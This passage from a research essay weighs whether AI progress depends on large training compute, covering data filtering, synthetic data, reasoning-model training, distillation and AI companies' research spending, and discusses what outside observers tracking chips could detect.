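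As the sample grows, a model must train for longer before unfiltered text overtakes filtered text. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Extrapolating to an archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would overtake a moderately filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP. They estimate that the largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 2,000 times less. The extrapolation is very uncertain, because the archive is 24,000 times larger than their largest sample.

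Fang and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that filtering is key at any compute budget. They compared ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset with one pass over a more loosely filtered dataset ten times its size. The strictly filtered data gave better results at every budget they tried, up to a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. This depended on increasing weight decay, which discourages a model from memorising repeated text. They also acknowledge that the result could reverse when data is much scarcer than compute.

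The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mohri and colleagues mainly measure loss, while Fang and colleagues average scores on 22 tests. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports that classifier-based filtering raises test scores without necessarily improving loss on high-quality text. Both studies also imply that filtering should still help in today's largest training runs, but neither shows how much of a twelvefold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP would remain at 10²⁶. Forethought's view that the gain from filtering shrinks as compute grows, and may be small at the frontier, seems fair.

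This is the opposite of the payoff claim. Developers limited to small training runs gain the most from filtering, and they can download the filtered dataset FineWeb for free. These gains help a rival reproduce capabilities that once took a much larger cluster, but they are a poor way to overtake the leader, whose runs are at the scale where filtering probably helps least.

### Rewritten and synthetic text

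Developers also use language models to write training text, often by rewriting web pages as tutorials, tables or lists of questions and answers. Like the Transformer's, this gain seems to grow with computing power. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues estimate that the best share of rewritten text for general web language is under 10 percent for a training run of 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and 32 percent for one of 10²² FLOP.

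Part of the reason is cost. A rewriter with *N*ᵣ parameters uses about 2*N*ᵣ FLOP to read each token and 2*N*ᵣ to write its replacement. If a fraction *R* of the *D* training tokens is rewritten text, the total, including the usual 6*ND* for training, is

*C* = 6*ND* + 4*N*ᵣ*RD*

Rewriting a tenth of the text with a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about 18 percent of the compute for a 500-million-parameter model. Rewriting almost a third of the text takes less than 2 percent of the compute for the 22-billion-parameter model that Roberts and colleagues trained.

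The researchers fitted their formula to training runs of at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 10²² FLOP, the model trained on 32 percent rewritten text did better than those trained on none, 50 percent or 100 percent, and its loss was within 1.1 percent of the forecast. Four models are too few to identify the best share precisely, but the formula predicted a result at about 33 times the compute of the largest run it was fitted to.

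Training the rewriter took about 10²³ FLOP, ten times as much as training the new model. Still, synthetic text seems to do more than pass on capabilities gained from earlier training compute. The new model did better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 kinds of text. In a second test with only 5 billion tokens of natural text, models of up to 3 billion parameters improved when trained on rewrites from a model of their own size that had been trained on the same text.

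Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data work has so far extracted quality that already existed in web pages, experts and software. To go beyond the best human work, it argues, AI systems would have to spend scarce compute constructing better examples than any they had seen. Forethought expects this to be possible but slower. If so, data work at the frontier will depend more on compute than it did between 2019 and 2025.

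### The compute behind the search

| Experiment | Approximate FLOP | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run in the recipe and corpus experiment | 10¹⁹ | 42 minutes |
| One FineWeb filtering test | 3 × 10²⁰ | 20 hours |
| Raw text overtaking filtered text, 10-billion-token sample | 6 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 days |
| Fang and colleagues' largest run | 2 × 10²² | 8 weeks |
| All of the FineWeb tests | 1.4 × 10²³ | 14 months |

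The times assume the same realistic chip speed as before. The last row is based on the 80,000 H100 hours that Penedo and colleagues estimate for over 70 models. No single test needs a large cluster. The full search for a good web corpus took more compute than Barnett records for Chinchilla scaling, but 1,000 chips could finish it in less than four days.

Small tests can still mislead, since a laboratory that trained only tiny models would conclude that raw text is always worse. Mohri and colleagues avoided this error with little compute by shrinking the data together with the model, so that a modest run behaved like an enormous one. Nobody has confirmed their forecast at full size, but the method shows that a small group can look for effects that matter only at scale. This counts against the discovery claim in the same way as Porian and colleagues' work on Chinchilla.

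### Traces outside the training run

An observer who tracked AI chips would miss most of this work. Removing duplicates runs on ordinary processors, and a secret project can start from Common Crawl without crawling the web itself. The final training run looks the same to the observer whichever text it uses. Penedo and colleagues note that companies often guard their methods as trade secrets, and even the makers of popular open models rarely publish their training data.

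Buying data is harder to hide because it involves many outsiders. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, which supplies data to AI companies, had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including the simulated tasks they use in reinforcement learning. According to Forethought, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, in an effort called Project Mercury. Unlike chip counts, such purchases show which skills a developer is trying to teach, but they give little indication of how well the teaching works. A government could recruit its own experts instead of buying data, and the filtering gains of 2019 to 2025 came from public web text that nobody had to buy.

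Generating synthetic text uses AI chips. If the rewriter is as large as the model in training, rewriting 32 percent of the text takes about 18 percent of the total compute by Roberts and colleagues' formula. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports comparable shares for a more elaborate method: 26.7 percent for a model with 400 million parameters and 19.2 percent for one with 1.1 billion. Shares like these would be a lot of compute for a frontier model. But a developer can rewrite each document separately, so the chips don't need fast connections to each other and can be spread across several sites. To an outside observer, they would look like chips answering customers' questions.

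## Reasoning models and other gains after pretraining

Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, without repeating the stage that uses the most compute. Some of the best evidence for critics of the argument is that the first techniques for turning ordinary language models into reasoning models used very little compute.

### Estimates from before reasoning models

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews 14 published techniques for improving a pretrained model. Some involve further training, while others only change how people use the model. For most of them, the paper uses other teams' results to estimate a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of these gains were above 5 and many were above 20, yet most of the techniques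 needed little or no extra training.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on some tests | 0.1% |
| Asking a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None, but answers cost about 10 times more |
| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% |
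| Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on maths tests | 10% |

Davidson and colleagues warn against trusting any single figure. Fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions gave a gain of over 3,900 when people judged how well it followed them, but no gain on many other language tests. One of their estimates for mathematics exceeded a million, which mainly reflects how little bigger pretraining runs improved scores on that test. They concede that some of their figures look implausible.

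They also noticed that larger models often gain more. For example, step-by-step reasoning helps large models most, and small models struggled to learn to use tools. They calculated each gain at one scale and chose not to extrapolate it to other scales. So even this early evidence that gains can take little compute gave some support for the payoff claim.

### How a model learns from checkable answers

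A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it gives an answer. Developers train one mainly by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a computer can check, such as maths problems with a single numerical answer or programming tasks with tests. DeepSeek has published its version of the method, which works like this:

1. The model receives a question and writes 16 separate attempts at it.
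2. A program gives each attempt a reward, mostly for a correct final answer. For a programming task, the code has to pass the tests.
3. The training software compares each attempt with the other 15. If an attempt's reward is *r*, its score is (*r* − mean)/(standard deviation), where both statistics come from the group of 16.
4. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. It limits how far each update can move the model from a recent version of itself.
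5. The process repeats with new questions.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 gives each correct attempt a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program checks only the final answer, so nobody has to write out a worked solution.

If all 16 attempts at a question fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a type of question 15 percent of the time will produce at least one correct attempt in 93 percent of its groups of 16. At a success rate of 1 percent, this falls to 15 percent of groups, and at 0.1 percent to fewer than 2 percent. A weak model therefore wastes nearly all the compute it uses on hard questions. Developers can reduce the problem by starting with easier questions, but the method still needs a base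 model that sometimes succeeds.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It attributed the model's performance to large-scale reinforcement learning but did not publish its method (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *s1*). Several other developers had their own reasoning models within months.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model behind DeepSeek-V3, to produce a model called R1-Zero. The training ran for 10,400 rounds, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

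R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, and it increasingly went back over its own work. It almost never used the word "wait" in the early rounds, but used it often after round 8,000. DeepSeek presents this behaviour as having emerged by itself. Some of the improvement came from the researchers doubling the maximum length of an attempt at about round 8,200, after which answer length and scores both jumped.

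Because R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read, DeepSeek built the final R1 in several stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and applied reinforcement learning, then used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 examples for another round of fine-tuning. A final stage of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2 percent for o1. On the 2025 exam, held after R1's training, R1 solved 75 percent of the problems and o1 solved 80 percent, so memorised answers cannot explain most of the result.

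The reinforcement learning ran on 512 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. R1-Zero took 198 hours and R1 about 80. Including the chip time for producing fine-tuning data, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $294,000. At the realistic chip speed used earlier, that is about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Pretraining the base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, so everything added after pretraining used about 8 percent as much compute.

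The $294,000 leaves out the cost of pretraining and of earlier trials with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips. DeepSeek says the promising results of those trials gave it the confidence to train the full-size model, so a smaller model was enough to show that the method worked. But DeepSeek already knew that OpenAI had succeeded with reinforcement learning. It also found that its pretraining text included many web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, and it accepts that the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

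### A reasoning model from a thousand examples

Muennighoff and colleagues, most of them at Stanford and the University of Washington, looked for the simplest way to get similar results. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Google Gemini reasoning model write out its working for each. They threw out questions that either of two smaller models could solve. From the rest, they chose 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with longer working.

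They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, on these 1,000 examples. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at the realistic speed. Pretraining a model of that size on one trillion tokens takes about 15,000 times as much compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost of the fine-tuning at a few tens of dollars.

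The original Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, and the fine-tuned model, s1, solved 15. The researchers raised this to 17, or 57 percent, with a crude trick. Whenever the model was about to stop working and answer, they blocked it and inserted the word "Wait", which often led it to find a mistake. OpenAI had reported 45 percent for o1-preview, the early version of o1. But o1-preview did better on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions, where it scored 73 percent and s1 scored 60.

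Only about 54 percent of the worked answers in the training set were correct. The model can't have learned much mathematics from a thousand examples, nearly half of them wrong, so the fine-tuning probably taught it to use abilities it already had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason is latent in the pretrained model. *Deep Learning for Physicists* connects s1 with an older hypothesis that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's knowledge and abilities, while post-training only teaches it how to present them. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* takes a similar view and reports that its author's team raised a small open model's average test score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged.

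If this is right, reasoning gains that take little compute are partly due to the large pretraining run that came before them. That gives the payoff claim only limited support, because the developer who does the fine-tuning need not have done the pretraining. The Stanford team, for example, downloaded Qwen2.5, which is available to anyone. An observer monitoring that team's chips could not have seen Alibaba's pretraining run, which happened earlier and elsewhere.

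The 26 minutes also leave out most of the work. Google had to train Gemini, which then had to answer all 59,029 questions. The choice of examples mattered too. Training on 1,000 examples picked at random gave much worse results, and training on the whole collection brought little further benefit. Even counting everything except the training of the two pretrained models, the project was tiny.

### Why copying is cheap

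Training one model on another's outputs is commonly called distillation. Strictly, the term means training a smaller model, the student, on the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, gives to every possible next token, but most people now also use it for training on written answers. A teacher's answer gives the student a complete example to imitate, whereas reinforcement learning gives it only a score for each attempt, and the student may need many attempts to find one good answer.

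DeepSeek tried both methods on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning alone raised its AIME score to 47.0 percent, while fine-tuning on R1's examples raised it to 72.6 percent. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. Two or three passes over them take roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for a model of this size, which eight H100s could perform in five to seven days if memory were not a constraint.

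| Model | How developers produced it | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Ordinary post-training | 26.7 | 49.0 |
| Qwen 32B | Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 examples from Gemini, plus "Wait" | 56.7 | 59.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 800,000 examples, mostly from R1's training | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary post-training | 39.2 | 59.1 |
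| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| o1 | Large-scale reinforcement learning, details secret | 79.2 | 75.7 |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the AIME has only 30 problems and Muennighoff and colleagues give o1 a score of 74.4, not 79.2. But the pattern among the students is clear, because neither s1 nor the distilled Qwen model beat its teacher. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 percent on the AIME, far below R1 but three times the score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's much larger model without reasoning training.

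Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation might let a developer approach broad frontier performance with several times less compute. The evidence is patchy. Savings look very large on a single test, where the distilled model can specialise, but much smaller across many tests. Distilled models also lose general knowledge, which is hard to fit into a small model. Epoch AI therefore guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute but does not close it.

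Davidson and colleagues identified the main limit of distillation in 2023. A developer cannot use it to improve the world's largest model, because no better model exists to act as its teacher. A rival might catch up by distilling a leading model and then overtake it with discoveries of its own, but the experiments on s1 and R1's students don't show anyone doing that. Like MIRI's estimate of algorithmic progress, they concern catching up with a capability that somebody else has already developed.

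The leader can also withhold its best models or hide their reasoning, which would leave student models with poorer training examples. Epoch AI expects that developers who rely on distillation will still have to build their own reinforcement learning environments to get models that reason well across many kinds of task.

### What reasoning training was worth

R1-Zero and o1 are a better test of the payoff claim than the distilled models, because their developers did not rely on a better teacher. In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated that, on the kinds of tests reasoning models are good at, reasoning training improved results about as much as ten times more pretraining compute. But on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software, R1 scored only 49.2 percent, compared with 42.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek attributed the small gain to the slow checking of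 answers, which had limited how much reinforcement learning it could do on such tasks.

The published estimates for R1 come close to the earlier example of a rival matching the leader with a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI puts total training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and about 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, though the o1 figure is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used little compute afterwards. If both estimates are right, DeepSeek nearly matched o1's mathematics scores with a tenth of the compute. Both developers used a reasoning method, so that cannot explain the gap, and DeepSeek must have saved compute elsewhere, perhaps in pretraining.

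Part of the gain also comes from writing longer answers, and part from training that makes answers better at any length. Ho and Berg credited about half to each. An analysis of the same test data, published in October 2025, gave much more credit to length. It compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an earlier model that it took to be the same model before reasoning training:

| Test | Points gained at equal answer length | Further points gained from longer answers |
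|---|---|---|
| Hardest MATH problems | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 |

Its result depends on that assumption about the earlier model, and the split is unreliable where scores approach 100 percent. Scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time answers grew longer by the same factor, so each further gain takes more compute than the last. Much of the improvement therefore depends on compute that developers use whenever a model answers a question, and an observer who counts only training runs would miss that compute.

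Generating more text without reasoning training doesn't work nearly as well. DeepSeek had GPT-4o answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised its score only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent. Muennighoff and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen. Repeated sampling helps less because separate attempts cannot build on one another, while a reasoning model can find and correct its own mistakes.

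### Does reinforcement learning need a large model?

Those who accept the payoff claim can reply that all of these gains were built on large pretrained models, and that reinforcement learning does poorly without one. Reinforcement learning needs some correct attempts to learn from, which is a reason to expect this. Forethought adds that in several studies, small models reached their limit at a much lower level than larger, longer-trained ones. It thinks the gain from reinforcement learning probably grows with scale, but says there is no conclusive evidence for this.

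DeepSeek's own comparison fits the reply. After reinforcement learning, the full-size base model scored 77.9 percent on the AIME, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 47.0. But DeepSeek's model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and the Qwen model uses all 32 billion, so the two pretraining runs took similar amounts of compute if Alibaba trained on a similar amount of text. In that case, the larger model may have scored higher because it can store more knowledge or was pretrained on better text, rather than because its pretraining run used more compute.

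The distilled models' scores are another reason to doubt that size alone explains performance. DeepSeek trained models from two open families, Qwen and Llama, on the same examples. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0 percent on the AIME, slightly below the Qwen model with less than half as many parameters.

A clean test of whether the gain from reasoning training depends on compute would be hard to design. Forethought points out that reinforcement learning follows many choices about data and pretraining, any of which could change the result. Its main value may also be in helping models with unfamiliar problems, which researchers have no agreed way to measure. Unlike the Transformer or Chinchilla scaling, reasoning training therefore has no curve showing how its gain changes with compute. The most likely reading of the evidence is that the gain grows with the size of the base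 model, but a 32-billion-parameter model, which is not frontier-scale, still got a large part of it.

### Reinforcement learning at frontier scale

The first reasoning models took little extra compute to train, partly because developers had barely started to scale up the new reinforcement learning stage. If that stage uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a developer can increase it a hundredfold before total training compute doubles. R1's stage used about 8 percent as much, so it could have grown twelvefold before matching pretraining.

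Developers used that room quickly. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a late 2025 article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that the cost of effective post-training was becoming comparable to that of pretraining. It cites Epoch AI researchers who thought that post-training compute could not keep growing at the same rate for much more than a year. Once the two stages use about the same amount of compute, a developer can no longer offset a large increase in one with a small cut to the other, and further growth requires more chips.

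Epoch AI tried to calculate a growth trend in post-training compute but found too little public data, because developers rarely say how they divide a model's training between pretraining and post-training. DeepSeek is an exception, but its figures cover only one model from the start of the period.

The increase gives the payoff claim limited support. It suggests that building the strongest reasoning model now takes a very large cluster for reinforcement learning as well as for pretraining. But R1 is direct evidence that reinforcement learning was also useful with less compute. A rival with a few hundred chips and a good open base model could have gotten most of the early gain, and would have fallen behind only when the leaders began using far more compute.

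### GPT-5, a stronger model from a smaller run

Tracking the size of pretraining runs could have misled an observer about OpenAI's models. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the one before it. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. But according to Transformer's article, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 (August 2025) used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 (February 2025).

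GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought it was worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5 was the stronger model, and the article attributes OpenAI's choice to two constraints at the time.

The first was a shortage of chips. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s over 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as fast, so a run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's would have needed about 800,000 H100s for months. Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips of all kinds at the start of 2025. Even by his lower estimate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 chips. It would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, leaving too few to serve customers and run experiments.

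The second constraint was economic, because reasoning training gave a comparable improvement for a tiny fraction of the cost. OpenAI could release a better model in the summer of 2025 by spending more on post-training, or wait perhaps a year for enough chips to pretrain a much bigger one. The estimate covers only pretraining, and OpenAI has not published how much compute it used for the rest of GPT-5's training, so the total may have fallen by less than the estimated pretraining compute did.

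xAI's Grok 4 shows the opposite error. According to the article, xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. An analyst who ranked developers by the size of their latest pretraining run would have put xAI well ahead of OpenAI.

Total computing capacity would have been a better guide to OpenAI's progress than the size of any single run. While its pretraining run shrank, its stock of chips grew, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly predicted that it would bring more than a million online by the end of 2025. An observer tracking data centres would have seen the company expanding fast and rightly expected better models, but could not have learned from the buildings that the improvement would come from reinforcement learning. The smaller run also looks like a pause in the longer trend of growth in pretraining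 compute. Epoch AI researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, though Josh You did not expect a run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

### How long the cheap phase lasted

At the frontier, reasoning training took little compute compared with pretraining for about a year. This period began no later than September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, and was ending by late 2025, as the two amounts became comparable. OpenAI must have developed o1 some time before announcing it, so the period was longer by an unknown number of months. Reasoning training still takes little compute for developers who only want to copy existing abilities, since the open models and examples remain available.

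A year would have been long enough to matter, since DeepSeek needed only about four months after the announcement of o1 to release a model that matched it in mathematics. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the basic method within about two weeks, which it finds believable but has not confirmed. Both developers knew from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning worked. If OpenAI had kept o1 secret, they would have had to discover that themselves, and information about its chips would have helped them little.

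How much compute OpenAI used to find the method is unknown, so o1 cannot settle the discovery claim. Epoch AI notes that the first reasoning model came from a company with a great deal of compute, as did modern language models and scaling laws, but concedes that the discovery itself may not have required so much. Large companies also employ many of the best researchers, so their record of discoveries doesn't show whether compute or talent was decisive.

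DeepSeek's reinforcement learning would have been very hard to spot because it used 512 chips for less than 12 days, far less compute than the company had already used to pretrain its base model. Even an observer who had measured both stages would have calculated a total of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the estimate for o1, and would probably have judged DeepSeek to be well behind. Investors and officials reacted to R1 after its release, when anyone could test it.

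Goemans (2026) describes a similar problem for rules that apply to individual models. These rules are based on the assumption that a model's abilities depend mainly on its training compute and data, so they become less effective as more progress comes from improvements made outside the base model. A threshold based on pretraining compute would treat DeepSeek-V3 and R1 almost identically, although R1 solved twice as many AIME problems.

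Distillation can leave a trail, but the company whose model is distilled is the one that sees it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, of training on answers from its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly collected them in at least 10 million exchanges. By one estimate, these contained about 100 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. A company that serves a model over the internet can look for signs of distillation in its own records, which are far more detailed than satellite images or electricity bills. But when a rival downloads an open model and runs it on its own chips, the developer has no such records.

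## How AI companies spend research compute

DeepSeek's $294,000 figure for R1 left out earlier trials, and Barnett's catalogue of 36 techniques left out failed experiments. Company accounts include both, because companies pay for computing time whether or not an idea works. A few such accounts have become public since 2024, and they suggest that AI companies spend several times as much on developing and testing improvements as on training the models they release.

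### Final training runs are a small part of the bill

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on research and development (R&D) compute with the cost of the final training runs that produced their released models. R&D compute covers all the compute a company uses to develop models.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Everything else, as chips running all year |
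|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 260,000 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 6,200 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 10,800 |

The last column is a rough conversion that assumes a chip like the H100 rents for $2 per hour. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers.

The rest of the money pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, models the company never releases, and tests of which ideas work before it commits to a final run. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 models, so the pattern is not limited to companies that sell their models.

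### How reliable the shares are

Epoch AI based its OpenAI estimate on press reports about documents that the company showed to investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion of spending on training compute for the year and $1 billion on research compute "amortized" over several years, meaning that the $1 billion was only one year's share of the research cost. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, which would make the full research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. The length of the period makes little difference to the share spent on final training runs, which would be 12 percent of the total with no amortization and 8 percent with a three-year period.

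The cost of the final runs is also an estimate. GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive run. Epoch AI assumes it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At the top of all three ranges, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the R&D total.

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai are firmer, because both companies listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts. Denain and Wu worked out the cost of the final runs from the models' estimated FLOP:

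cost = FLOP / (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A pretraining run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H800 chips costs about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour and 25 percent utilisation, where utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Across the ranges that Denain and Wu consider plausible, the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three. Much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the estimate falls from 22.6 to about 12 percent, but that is too low because the total still includes MiniMax's research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because its published figure covers only fees to outside suppliers and leaves out research on hardware that Z.ai owns.

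These are also shares of money, not of FLOP. Chips do less arithmetic per hour in research than in a final run, because jobs fail, researchers stop to find errors, and machines sit idle between experiments. If research chips did a third as much arithmetic per hour, final runs that take 9.6 percent of the money would take about 24 percent of the FLOP, which is still a minority but about 2.5 times their share of the money.

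### Newer figures from Anthropic

Anthropic published more recent accounts in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. The estimate subtracts $2.38 billion for serving customers and at most $640 million for free access from the total. The equivalent figure a year earlier was $1.20 billion, about a fifth as much.

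Spending has since risen further. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's total compute bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than in the entire first half of the year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026).

These totals include compute used to serve customers, and Anthropic runs all its work on one shared pool of chips without disclosing how it divides them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much compute went to final training runs in 2026, or whether the proportions from 2024 and 2025 still hold.

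### Why heavy spending supports the discovery claim

Companies have a strong incentive to avoid waste on this scale. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of the year. Both chose to rent more chips when they could have hired many more researchers instead.

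Economists can use such choices to estimate roughly how much compute and staff each contribute to research. If a company divides its budget well, its last dollar spent on chips brings as much research as its last dollar spent on people. Cunningham and colleagues show that an input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the company uses 1 percent more of that input. By this reasoning, 1 percent more compute would raise MiniMax's research effort by about 0.75 percent, and 1 percent more staff would raise it by about 0.25 percent. These estimates are crude because the compute includes final runs and the staff include people who do no research. Whitfill cites a more even split for OpenAI in 2024, with $700 million spent on salaries and $1 billion on research compute.

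This spending is better evidence for the discovery claim than any single paper, because it includes failed experiments. It is also evidence of what well-informed people believe, since companies would not pay for experiments if they thought a good theorist could replace them.

### Why it does not settle the matter

A company can spend more on experiments than it needs to, partly to finish them sooner. MiniMax's spending outside its final runs paid for about 55 million chip-hours, which 6,200 chips could supply in a year or 1,600 chips in four years. A company with competitors will pay for the faster option, but a government with a secret project might accept the slower one, although it would risk someone else publishing the method first.

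Companies also pay to explore many directions at once. If a company tries a hundred equally expensive ideas and one works, it spends a hundred times what the successful trial cost. Company accounts therefore measure the cost of searching broadly and reliably, whereas a single hidden breakthrough requires somebody to find only one good method.

In addition, the R&D total includes work other than the search for new methods, such as generating synthetic data and training models that the company decides not to sell. OpenAI's total also includes derisking runs, which prepare for a particular final run. A rival with no plans for a frontier-sized model could skip most of these. Cunningham and colleagues say outsiders do not know how experiment compute is divided, and they ask companies to publish the breakdown.

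Small trials, unlike a final pretraining run, can be spread over separate machines. A thousand trials on eight chips each need 8,000 chips, but the trials exchange no data, so the machines could be in a thousand different buildings. A search that uses a lot of compute may therefore never occupy a large cluster. The bigger tests shortly before a final run do need many connected chips. How much compute goes to each kind of test is unknown.

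### Can researchers substitute for compute?

The discovery claim would fail if enough good researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments or working out more in advance. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers can do this. They were studying whether AI systems that do AI research could cause runaway progress without additional chips, but their measurement is also relevant to a rival with many researchers and few chips.

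They use a standard formula from economics, in which research effort *F* depends on research compute *K* and labour *L*:

*F* = (*γK*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and adding researchers can increase effort without limit even if compute stays fixed. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute limits effort no matter how many researchers there are. At σ = 0, extra researchers contribute nothing without extra compute.

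Suppose researchers and compute have equal weight, and a company multiplies its researchers by 100 without buying any chips. Research effort rises about 35-fold if σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 2.58, and doesn't rise if σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. σ is above 1 if a 1 percent fall in the relative price of compute leads companies to use more than 1 percent more compute per employee. The 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

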